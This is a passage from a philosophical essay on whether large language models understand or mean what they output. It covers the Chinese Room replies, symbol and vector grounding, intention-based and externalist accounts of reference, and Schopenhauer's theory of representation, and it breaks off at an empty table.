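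Searle considers the related idea that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He says the English one knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the question was whether something other than the man knows more. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, finds it implausible that the population of India could carry out the program and so create an understanding that none of them had. This sounds strange, but no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either.

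These two replies show that the man's ignorance is poor evidence about whether the system understands, but they give little reason to think that it does. Cole's example is suggestive, but a novelist can also invent a character who has a height, ate breakfast and knows no Korean, and few people would say that this creates a second mind. The same doubt applies to LLMs, which can answer in the voice of almost any character.

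### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room would not understand, but argue that it could if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs. It could then learn what hamburgers are by handling them. Those who make this "robot reply" accept that syntax alone is not enough for meaning, and even that a program alone is not enough for a mind. But they think a program with the right connections to the world would be enough.

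Searle points out this concession and then moves the room into the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this, and the extra symbols teach him no Chinese. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a computer's internal states, which doesn't show that every link would fail. The question of whose understanding is at issue also arises here. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the robot goes on a rampage through Tokyo while Searle follows his rules and notices nothing. He would not be guilty of the damage because the robot's acts are not his, so its knowledge need not be his either. Supporters of the robot reply still have to explain which connections to the world give symbols their meaning.

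The "brain simulator reply" is a more direct attack on the premise about syntax. Its supporters imagine a program that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. They ask how the speaker can understand the story if the machine doesn't, and they present the simulation as a case where the right syntax is enough for understanding.

In response, Searle replaces the symbols with water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, and the man looks up which valves to open and close. The correct answers come out at the far end, but neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. Searle says the simulation copies the pattern in which nerve cells fire but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

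The version with the man at the valves relies on a different kind of evidence from the original room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. In the original, Searle could report that he himself didn't understand. The man at the valves only helps run the machinery, so we have to rely on a feeling that waterworks can't understand anything. Zenon Pylyshyn challenged that feeling in 1980 by imagining that someone replaces your brain cells, one by one, with chips that respond to their inputs exactly as the cells did. You would go on speaking as before and never say that anything had changed, but if the chips lacked the brain's special powers, your words would at some point stop meaning anything to you. Searle could accept this result without contradicting himself, but it means that understanding could disappear without affecting anything a person says or does.

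Some critics combine the proposals into a robot that contains a simulated brain and behaves exactly like a person. Searle agrees that we would naturally credit such a robot with a mind, but says we would stop once we learned it was running a formal program. Stopping would be reasonable only if we already had reason to think that a formal program can't produce understanding.

### Behaviour, speed and scale

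We never observe other people's understanding directly. We judge it by what they say and do, and a computer could in principle do equally well. Proponents of this "other minds reply" argue that Searle applies a double standard, because he accepts that other people have mental contents on evidence that he would dismiss in a machine. They do not reject any of the premises outright.

Searle answers that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He is right to separate the two, since a fever is different from a thermometer reading even if we know of it only through the reading. But if behaviour doesn't settle whether a machine understands, we need to know what would. Searle relies on the fact that machines run programs, so his answer depends again on the premise about syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the further difficulty that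 if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. One possible answer is that selection favoured useful behaviour, and understanding happens to be how animal brains produce it.

The remaining objection is that we should not trust our intuition about the room. Churchland and Churchland invent a parallel case, set soon after James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and declares Maxwell wrong. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it oscillates too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. A man shuffling symbols might likewise be carrying out the right process in a form we fail to recognise. If our intuition about the Chinese Room is worthless, the room can't establish the premise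 about syntax.

Searle says the analogy fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols, considered purely as symbols, have none. That distinguishes light from an abstract program, but not from a running program, which is a physical process.

Critics of the argument disagree about whether the room's slowness matters. Daniel Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that reasons too slowly to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't rule out thought. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, even if intelligence requires speed. The room's slowness and size matter mainly because they make the example hard to imagine properly. Churchland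 and Churchland calculate that simulating the brain with one person for each of its 10¹¹ neurons, and a runner for each of the roughly 1,000 connections per neuron, would take at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a crowd could do.

### When the rulebook is learned

Programmers wrote Schank's scripts by hand, whereas an LLM's parameters come from training. *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (Kim, 2026) argues that this difference makes the Chinese Room less persuasive. Some thought experiments depend on the structure of a situation. The trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, is just as difficult if the trolley is a self-driving car. Others, among which Kim includes the Chinese Room, depend on a picture of how a system works. The Chinese Room persuades us through the image of a man leafing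 through a rulebook, which can stay vivid even after it no longer matches the technology.

Kim finds two assumptions in the Chinese Room. The first is that a designer wrote the rules in advance and that the symbols are isolated, so that "mountain" is no more related to "river" than to any other word. Kim argues that LLMs differ because training places words in a system of distances and directions. Kim also cites findings that models trained only on text form internal maps of places, and that models trained only on lists of game moves form internal maps of the board. The second assumption is that the system has no access to what it is processing. Against this, Kim cites experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal state and the best model correctly named it about 20% of the time. A model's ordinary statements about itself are much weaker evidence. For example,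 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, but when asked about Searle, it answered that it had no genuine comprehension.

More broadly, Kim proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a profile, U = (S, M, P). S is how far a system's internal states capture the structure of the world, M is how much access it has to those states, and P is whether it has subjective experience. Kim gives the Chinese Room an S and M near zero but a high P, because the man is conscious, and gives LLMs a substantial S, a limited M and an unknown P. On this reading, the room shows only that experience without the other two is not understanding.

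This reading has two weaknesses. First, the man is conscious, but his consciousness is his own, not the system's, and he has no experience of understanding Chinese. Crediting the system with a high P ignores the distinction between the man and the system, which the systems reply depends on. Second, it is doubtful that S is near zero. Rules that let someone converse like a native speaker on any subject would probably have to capture a great deal about the world, even if Searle describes them as "squiggle" and "squoggle". In his set-up, the rulebook could be an LLM.

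Kim does not say that LLMs understand or claim to refute Searle. In *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, published by Nonzero, Robert Wright goes further and declares Searle's classic argument dead. He argues that LLMs have semantics because their word vectors amount to a map of meaning. He illustrates this with a two-dimensional map of lethality and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, from the scorpion and √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, from the tiger. An LLM's map has thousands of dimensions. Wright adds that systems that accept images can also connect the word "apple" with an apple in front of a camera.

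Searle could reply that the coordinates are more symbols. Wright supplies the axis labels "lethality" and "speed", and without them the map is a list of numbers. Searle had also dealt with cameras in his answer to the robot reply. But Wright is correct that the picture of a man matching shapes leaves out a structure that LLMs contain, one that reflects how the things words stand for resemble and differ from one another. Whether this structure amounts to meaning depends on what meaning requires. Wright recommends defining understanding as the use of information-processing structures that serve the same functions as those behind human understanding. On that definition LLMs have at least part of it, but Searle would reject the definition.

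Wright also says that the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, which Searle made central in later summaries. The paper does mention it, when Searle says that other kinds of chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it". But Wright's underlying point is sound, since the original argument does not use consciousness as a premise.

A defender of Searle can give both Kim and Wright a simpler answer, that a trained model is still a program. Searle said in 1980 that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's system. When neural networks became popular, he argued that they changed nothing, because one processor can compute step by step anything that many units can compute in parallel. He also imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in a network. None of them would understand the answers they produced together.

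In principle, the man in the room could also run an LLM with a pencil and never learn any Chinese. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 250 million steps. At one step every ten seconds without a break, a single token would take him about 80 years. He could do the training by hand as well, and would end up with a rulebook that no programmer had written and that he couldn't read.

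This answer succeeds against one of the replies from 1990, in which Churchland and Churchland argued that neural networks escape the argument because they transform patterns of activity instead of manipulating symbols by rules. But LLMs run on digital computers, and every step is a formal operation on numbers. If the premise that programs are formal was true of Schank's program, it is also true of LLMs.

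But working through an LLM by hand also makes the systems reply more convincing. The man could carry out the steps in which the model settles whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment without knowing it, because no single multiplication is about bats. Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, calls Searle's extension of the argument to neural networks fallacious, and elsewhere says that the players' ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the simulation as a whole fails to understand. Anyone could read the scripts in Schank's program and see how little they contained, so the philosopher Andy Clark agrees with Searle that the program knew nothing about restaurants. But he doesn't agree that the same must be true of neural networks. Nobody can say what their parameters represent without studying them, and the man doing the calculations by hand is in no position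 to do that.

### What the argument establishes

Even if we accept that nothing in the room understands Chinese, the argument shows only that one system can run the program perfectly without understanding. Running the program therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, but other systems that run it might still understand. Similarly, a violin bowed in a vacuum makes no sound, which proves that bowing the strings is not enough to produce sound, but violins in concert halls still make sound because there is air around the strings.

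Searle described strong AI as the claim that a computer with the right program must be thinking, because thinking is nothing more than running such a program. He distinguished this from the claim that the computer might be thinking. Computers give off heat and noise, and he saw no logical reason why they couldn't also give off consciousness. He considered the idea scientifically out of the question, but said that the Chinese Room was not meant to refute it.

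How much this leaves open depends on what understanding requires. The room passes every conversational test, so on an ability-based account that counts only conversation, it understands and Searle's description of the case is wrong. On a model-based account, the answer depends on what the rules represent, which his description leaves out. Those who think understanding requires experience can accept the man's report about himself, but they can't tell from it whether anything else in the room has experiences. Those who hold the history requirement can agree with Searle that no program is enough on its own, then ask how each actual system's words came to be connected with the things they are about.

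## Reference, intention and contact with the world

A word refers to something when it stands for it, as "Paris" stands for a city. Nearly all philosophers agree that language needs some such connection with the world to mean anything. An LLM trained only on text has had no contact with Paris or anything else people write about, so its words may stand for nothing.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases based on an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. The ants have said nothing about anyone, even though you can read their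 pattern as a sentence. If an LLM outputs the same words, we need to know whether they are more like Luke's message or the ants' pattern.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) asks how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up is defined by more characters, which you then have to look up too. You could learn exactly which strings lead to which without discovering that one of them means "horse".

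Harnad's question differs from the one behind Searle's Chinese Room, which is whether a computer understands. Harnad asks whether a computer's symbols are about anything, and they could be even if the system understood nothing. He was also more hopeful than Searle. He proposed linking some names to sensory representations that record the shapes objects project onto the senses and the features that distinguish categories. A system that could recognise horses and stripes this way could then learn "zebra" from a description.

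Harnad was criticizing the AI of his time, which followed explicit rules for handling symbols. LLMs calculate with vectors instead, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the difficulty remains. A vector's position relative to others reflects how words relate to other words, so the system seems to have exchanged a merry-go-round of symbols for a "carousel of numbers".

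### The octopus and the parrots

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the islanders discuss, such as coconuts, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that nobody could learn this relation from words alone.

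They also predicted that the octopus would fail to give a suitable answer if one islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that LLMs often answer such questions plausibly, so in their own version of the story the islanders may never notice the change. The failed prediction suggests that text can teach a system to give sensible answers about unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't settle whether those answers mean anything.

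In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together according to probabilities and without regard to meaning. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on LLMs, Durt and Krämer object that parroting can't explain how a system gives meaningful responses to so many different prompts. They think nobody has yet properly explained how a system can do this without understanding, but they don't conclude that LLMs understand.

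Both arguments were about systems that learned from text, and the original octopus story no longer describes the leading systems. Many current models also take in images and sound, and the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do. An octopus with a robot arm and a camera on the beach could look at coconuts and find out whether its catapult worked.

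It is less clear that pictures solve Harnad's problem, because a computer receives a picture as numbers too. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would link the word "coconut" to the look, feel and sound of coconuts far more richly than any LLM does. But like an LLM, it would have only records of other people's contact with coconuts, and linking one set of records to another doesn't explain what makes either set about coconuts.

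### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a more general argument, which does not depend on whether a system has ever been in contact with coconuts. It has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
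2. LLMs do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore, what LLMs produce has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, believes it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, so her listeners naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

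Intentions seem to matter for many other expressions. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if an LLM produced such sentences without any intentions, nothing would determine what the sentences expressed.

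Ambiguity alone does not support such a sweeping conclusion. Even if nothing settles which kind of bat is meant, the sentence has only two possible meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a broader argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and people could use any set of them as a language in infinitely many ways. Conventions select one of these ways, but they differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be about the storage space at the back of a car. Something has to determine which convention applies to a given use of the sentence, and they argue that this is the speaker's intention.

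They do not claim that intention is enough. Sita can't say this sentence to Canadians in Toronto and mean the back of a car, since she has no reason to expect them to work that out. They also allow the attitudes they require to be implicit, since requiring speakers to reflect on conventions would rule out young children. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she intends to talk about the animal in the sense that a thought containing the first concept explains why she said "bat".

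### Do LLMs lack the intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by arguing that an LLM loses information about meaning at the first step, because tokens need not be meaningful units. They add that the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the equipment. Neither point is convincing. Letters are not units of meaning either, yet people read without difficulty. And the vector for "bat" is the same only when it enters the model, before attention adjusts it to the context.

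They also point out that the same type of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, and infer that it cannot distinguish language from "the brain activity of a fish". That is true of the architecture before training, but a model trained on trillions of words may contain a great deal that a model of proteins does not.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that, because developers train LLMs to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have are about which tokens go together. They contrast an LLM with Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in New York, to New York University. She works out which places the names refer to, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that this station is near the university, and says so because she wants to answer truthfully. An LLM calculates probabilities and picks a token partly at random. Sita could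 word her answer in different ways and still express the same belief, whereas an LLM may give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions.

The comparison assumes that the LLM has no stored information about Jackson Heights itself, only about the tokens in its name. The training objective doesn't establish this, since a model might predict text about the subway by representing how the stations are connected. A system that gives inconsistent answers is unreliable, but it might still mean what it says, as unreliable people can.

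Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a further argument that such findings would not refute. Any vectors researchers discover can be interpreted in infinitely many ways, so the discovery would not by itself show that any of them is about a station. Harnad raised the same problem. The second premise is therefore only as secure as the claim that nothing connects an LLM's internal states with particular things in the world.

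### Why meaningless text would still be useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even if the outputs are meaningless, people can learn a lot from them because readers supply the meaning. Someone who sees a trail in the sand that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", for example, will automatically read it as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning".

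Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly. On their view, no fact settles what "bat" means in this answer. You take it to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and so you learn something true. In their example about Malik, they even credit ChatGPT as the source for the average height of five-year-old boys.

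This explains why people read the outputs as sentences, but not why the sentences are so often true. People could not learn zoology by pretending that ant trails were English sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that their view raises the question of how people gain knowledge from text that is not testimony, and they leave it open. One possible answer is that LLMs resemble instruments. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though it means nothing by its reading, because the height of the liquid depends on how warm the room is. If the sentences of an LLM likewise depend on how things are, the LLM has a kind of connection to the world that the ants lack, and some philosophers think that meaning consists of such connections.

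### Borrowing a reference

Mandelkern and Linzen challenge the idea that speakers need any contact with a thing, or much information about it, to refer to it. Suppose Luke texts you a false sentence about Peano, and it is the only sentence about Peano he has ever read. His one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel and not Peano, yet his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. If it referred to Gödel, his message would have been true. They conclude that the name refers to Peano because of its history. Luke picked it up from people who picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

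This view, known as externalism, owes much to Saul Kripke and to Putnam. In Putnam's best-known example, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both believe the same things about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that each community has been talking about. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Their word "elm" still refers to elms, because they use it for whatever the experts would call an elm.

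LLMs learn from text whose words have histories of this kind. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model can know or discover those histories, since Luke refers to Peano despite being mistaken about the history of the name. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man called Izzy who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to use the screen competently and wrote "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he was a speaker of the language and that he could refer to Peano.

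The example shows that isolation does not prevent reference, but Izzy presumably has a mind and wants to get out, and the example does not show that an LLM is similar enough to Izzy to refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen recognise this. They think whether LLMs can refer depends entirely on whether they belong to a community of speakers, which may require an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They leave open whether LLMs can have such an intention, but warn against expecting more of them than of children.

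Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but reply that borrowing a reference takes an intention too. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is not using the name to refer to the emperor, because doing so would require intending to use it as the person they heard it from did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to speak like everyone else would not settle which bat a speaker means.

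The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the chain, but not that keeping it intact requires a separate intention. An LLM that writes about Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo has not renamed anything. But neither have the ants, and their "Peano" does not refer to Peano. The relevant difference may be that the LLM's use of the name depends on how people have used it, while the ants' pattern would be the same if Peano had never lived.

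Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a version of externalism that does not require intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, a name in an LLM's output refers to the main causal source of the information associated with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while an LLM has a single vector for the name. If most of the training text was about the boxer Muhammad Ali, a model that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This objection again leaves out how context changes a vector. Their deeper objection is that most effects do not represent their causes, just as a footprint does not refer to a foot.

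Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that LLMs' words have a derived meaning, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, but object that an LLM composes new text. Lederman and Mahowald think the process still preserves meaning because it is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. To test this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its members produced exactly the same texts as English speakers, an LLM would learn the same parameters from them and give the same outputs, so the outputs can't depend on what the words mean.

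The test is a problem for the claim about sensitivity. But an externalist can accept its result and still hold that the outputs have meaning, because people on Earth and Twin Earth also say the same things about "water" while referring to different liquids. It is also hard to see how the two communities in the test could produce the same texts. People who used "coconut" for telegraphs would not write that coconuts grow on trees unless their world, or their beliefs about it, differed greatly from ours.

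### Meaning as a role among other states

Another reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye is that words can have meaning without a connection to the world. According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from the role its associated concept plays in a person's reasoning. The clearest example is "and". Anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers both A and B from "A and B", understands what "and" means. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that LLMs can capture such roles because they learn relations between words better than anything else.

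Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that an LLM may follow the rules for "and", but deny that this makes its "and" meaningful. They compare the LLM to an AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1s and 0s could stand for true and false, for high and low voltage or for bright and dim. Even if they stand for true and false, we can't tell from the pattern which is which. If 1 is true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, as with "and". If 1 is false, the output is false only when both inputs are false, as with "or". Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a system expresses "and" only if the items it joins already have meanings that can be true or false.

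Coelho Mollo and Millière are more generous about logical words, which do not stand for things and may get all their meaning from their relations to one another. But they agree that relations are not enough for a word like "coconut". In one experiment they describe, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numbers that computers use for those colours, and the model produced good numbers for other colour words. The relations among its colour words resembled those among colours. But that structure will also match other things, so something else must make it a representation of colours.

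The media theorist M. Beatrice Fazi accepts that the connection is missing but thinks that LLMs produce real language anyway. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson explains Fazi's view that an LLM combines its representations into a coherent whole, a model of "a world" and not of the world outside. Denson questions whether the idea of a separate world makes sense. He suggests that an LLM's words are about the same objects that people talk about, though perhaps imperfectly.

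### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. They draw on theories that philosophers developed for animals and people, and propose two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't represent fire, since a representation must be able to be wrong. Selection can explain how something in the brain can be wrong. Some neurons in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges was useful. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its function, so it has misrepresented what is in front of the eye.

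LLMs can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about things they see, measure and handle, and their writing reflects what those things are like. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet we accept that their thoughts are about uranium. An LLM is also connected to things through people's reports, although unlike any person, it depends on such reports for everything.

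Predicting the next token may not be enough to meet the second condition, because a prediction succeeds when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, usually with instructions to prefer truthful ones. Suppose an internal state carries information about the boiling point of water and helps the model answer correctly. Training then strengthens the state because of how water behaves, which gives the state a function that involves the world. If the state later contributes to a wrong answer, it misrepresents water.

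This argument is weaker where raters reward what they believe, or what sounds convincing. If they share a misconception, training will favour internal states that reproduce it, and the function of these states is arguably to please the raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a function does not require accuracy. Most of a prey animal's predator detections may be wrong, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. But here we are already assuming that the function is to track predators, and for LLMs it is unclear whether training selects for truth or for approval. The argument is stronger when an automatic checker runs the model's code and rewards it only if the program works, because the reward then does not depend on anyone's opinion.

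This account implies that cameras and robot bodies matter less than people often assume. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match images with their captions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in its training that gave its internal states the function of being right about the world. In SayCan, a robot system, an LLM turned "bring me an apple" into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software moved the robot. The robot's success or failure had no effect on the LLM's training, so the body did not give the LLM's internal states this function. Another system, by contrast, explored a virtual room where it encountered labels such as "This is a dax", and it earned rewards for picking up the right object when told to. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its names referred to objects in that virtual world.

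In a 2026 post on the philosophy site Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière report that more systems now resemble this last one. Models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language and records of movement together, and training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. They also raise the possibility that what an LLM represents is partly alien, in that it tracks features of the world that are useful for prediction but correspond to no human concept. Its state for "coconut" could then be about something in the world, but not exactly what people call coconuts.

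A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until the controllers guide a machine successfully, and asks what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that there is little difference, because they claim only that some internal states of LLMs are about things, not that LLMs have minds. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that the connection between representations and things is the one that matters, but maintains that the problem is unsolved. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention the vector grounding problem but don't discuss this solution. Their remarks on human feedback suggest that they would reject it, because they see this stage of training as more practice in predicting tokens. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, however, practice in predicting tokens can give a state a further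 function, just as natural selection gave some neurons the function of detecting edges.

### One text, two ways to process it

In *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, the philosopher Sybille Krämer agrees with the sceptics that LLMs are blind to meaning, but she sees this as the source of their power, not a defect. She holds that the same written text exists in two forms. People can divide it into words and sentences and interpret them, while a machine can divide it into tokens and calculate how often and how close together they occur. She compares this to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. Nobody can see both animals at once, but both are really there in the drawing, just as both forms are in the text.

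The German word *Bank* can mean a financial institution or a bench. A reader knows which one the writer means by understanding the sentence, whereas an LLM relies on neighbouring words such as "credit" or "pond". The LLM treats the difference between the two meanings as a distance in a vector space. Texts also contain statistical patterns that their writers don't know about, and a model might use these to estimate how far Palermo is from Berlin even if no text states it.

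People also sometimes work with symbols without interpreting them. Anyone who has learned written multiplication can get the right answer by following the rules, without thinking about what the digits stand for or why the method works. Mathematicians calculated with zero for centuries before they had a satisfactory account of what it meant. In Krämer's view, LLMs extend this technique from numbers to ordinary language, and people restore the meaning when they read the result.

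Krämer's comparison explains how a system could produce readable text by calculation alone, but it gives less support to her claim that the system is blind to meaning. One could describe everything that happens in Sita's brain when she says "bat" as signals between neurons, without mentioning animals, and she would still be talking about an animal. Likewise, a complete description of a model in terms of tokens leaves open whether a description in terms of meaning is also true of it.

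### Meaning, speaking and understanding

Much of this debate fails to separate the claims that an LLM's words have no meaning, that the model means nothing by them, and that it does not understand them. The photocopy of *Silent Spring* shows that the first claim can be false when the other two are true, because the words on it have meaning although the photocopier neither means nor understands anything. A person can also say something meaningful without understanding it. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without learning which kind of bat it was, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that her report takes its meaning from the original speaker, and that she may not know what she has said.

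Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for the claim about words by denying that LLMs have any beliefs about what words mean or any intention to communicate, so if they are right, all three claims are true. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only whether an LLM's words refer, and set aside whether the model refers to anything by using them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not attributing understanding to LLMs. They note that neurons that represent edges do not understand edges, and they think an LLM's internal states may likewise represent things without understanding them.

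*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a connection with the world achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it makes error possible. A system whose states are about nothing can be neither right nor wrong about coconuts. If understanding consists in having an accurate internal model, the connection also determines what the model represents, and therefore what it has to match to be accurate. But it does not make the model accurate or detailed. Luke's message refers to Peano even though Luke understands almost nothing about him.

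## Schopenhauer on representation, perception and will

People often use words they barely understand, as Luke does when he writes about Peano. Schopenhauer (1788–1860) offers a general explanation in *The World as Will and Presentation*. Words express concepts, and concepts take their content from perception, but people can keep combining the words after they have lost touch with the perceptions. He also held that perception shows us only one side of things, and that we know the other side through our own will.

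Few authors have applied these ideas to AI, and the attempts are brief. Downes, who writes about education and technology, translates "will and representation" as "algorithm and model". But an algorithm is a set of rules that anyone can write down, while for Schopenhauer each of us knows the will directly in our own body. One can still build two arguments about generative models from Schopenhauer's work. The premises about people and the world are his, but the premises about machines are a reconstruction.

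### The world as representation

For Schopenhauer, everything we know is a representation (*Vorstellung*), including our own hands when we look at them. The subject is whatever knows these representations, and it never appears among them. He concludes that "whatever exists, exists only for the subject", so if every subject vanished, the world as representation would vanish too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Schopenhauer*, the German word *Vorstellung* can mean a representation, a presentation, an idea or a mental image. Jonathan Bennett, who prepared the English version of the book, chose "presentation" because a representation is normally *of* something else, and Schopenhauer denies that any further object lies behind the one we perceive. Engineers use "representation" in the sense Bennett wanted to avoid, to mean something that carries information about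 something else.

This starting point leads Schopenhauer to reject materialism. Materialists begin with matter and work up through chemistry, plants and animals to a mind that knows things. He finds this circular because matter is already an object for a knowing subject. If he is right, nobody could find a subject by inspecting the inside of a machine or a brain, since both are objects.

### Understanding and reason

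Schopenhauer uses the word "understanding" (*Verstand*) only for the ability to grasp cause and effect immediately, which we use whenever we see or touch something. Light changes the state of the eye, but this sensation is only raw data. Through the understanding, we pass from the effect in the eye to its cause and perceive that cause as an object in space, such as a cup on a table. This step involves no reasoning and is so immediate that we notice only the cup.

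Illusions occur when an effect has both a usual cause and a rare one. The understanding attributes the effect to the usual cause, so a straight stick looks broken in water and the moon looks larger near the horizon. Someone who knows the explanation still sees the illusion, because reasoning can correct a judgement but not a perception.

Schopenhauer thinks all animals have understanding, because they recognise objects and act on what they recognise. He tells of an elephant that had crossed many bridges on its journey to Europe but hesitated at one that looked too flimsy for its weight, although people and horses were crossing it. But orangutans, he says, will warm themselves at a fire they find and won't add wood to keep it burning. He takes this as proof that tending a fire requires deliberation, and that deliberation requires abstract concepts.

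Only people can form such concepts, and Schopenhauer calls this ability reason (*Vernunft*). It makes language, science and long-term planning possible. When we listen to someone talk, we usually grasp the sense directly, in concepts, without turning the words into a rush of mental pictures.

| | Understanding (*Verstand*) | Reason (*Vernunft*) |
|---|---|---|
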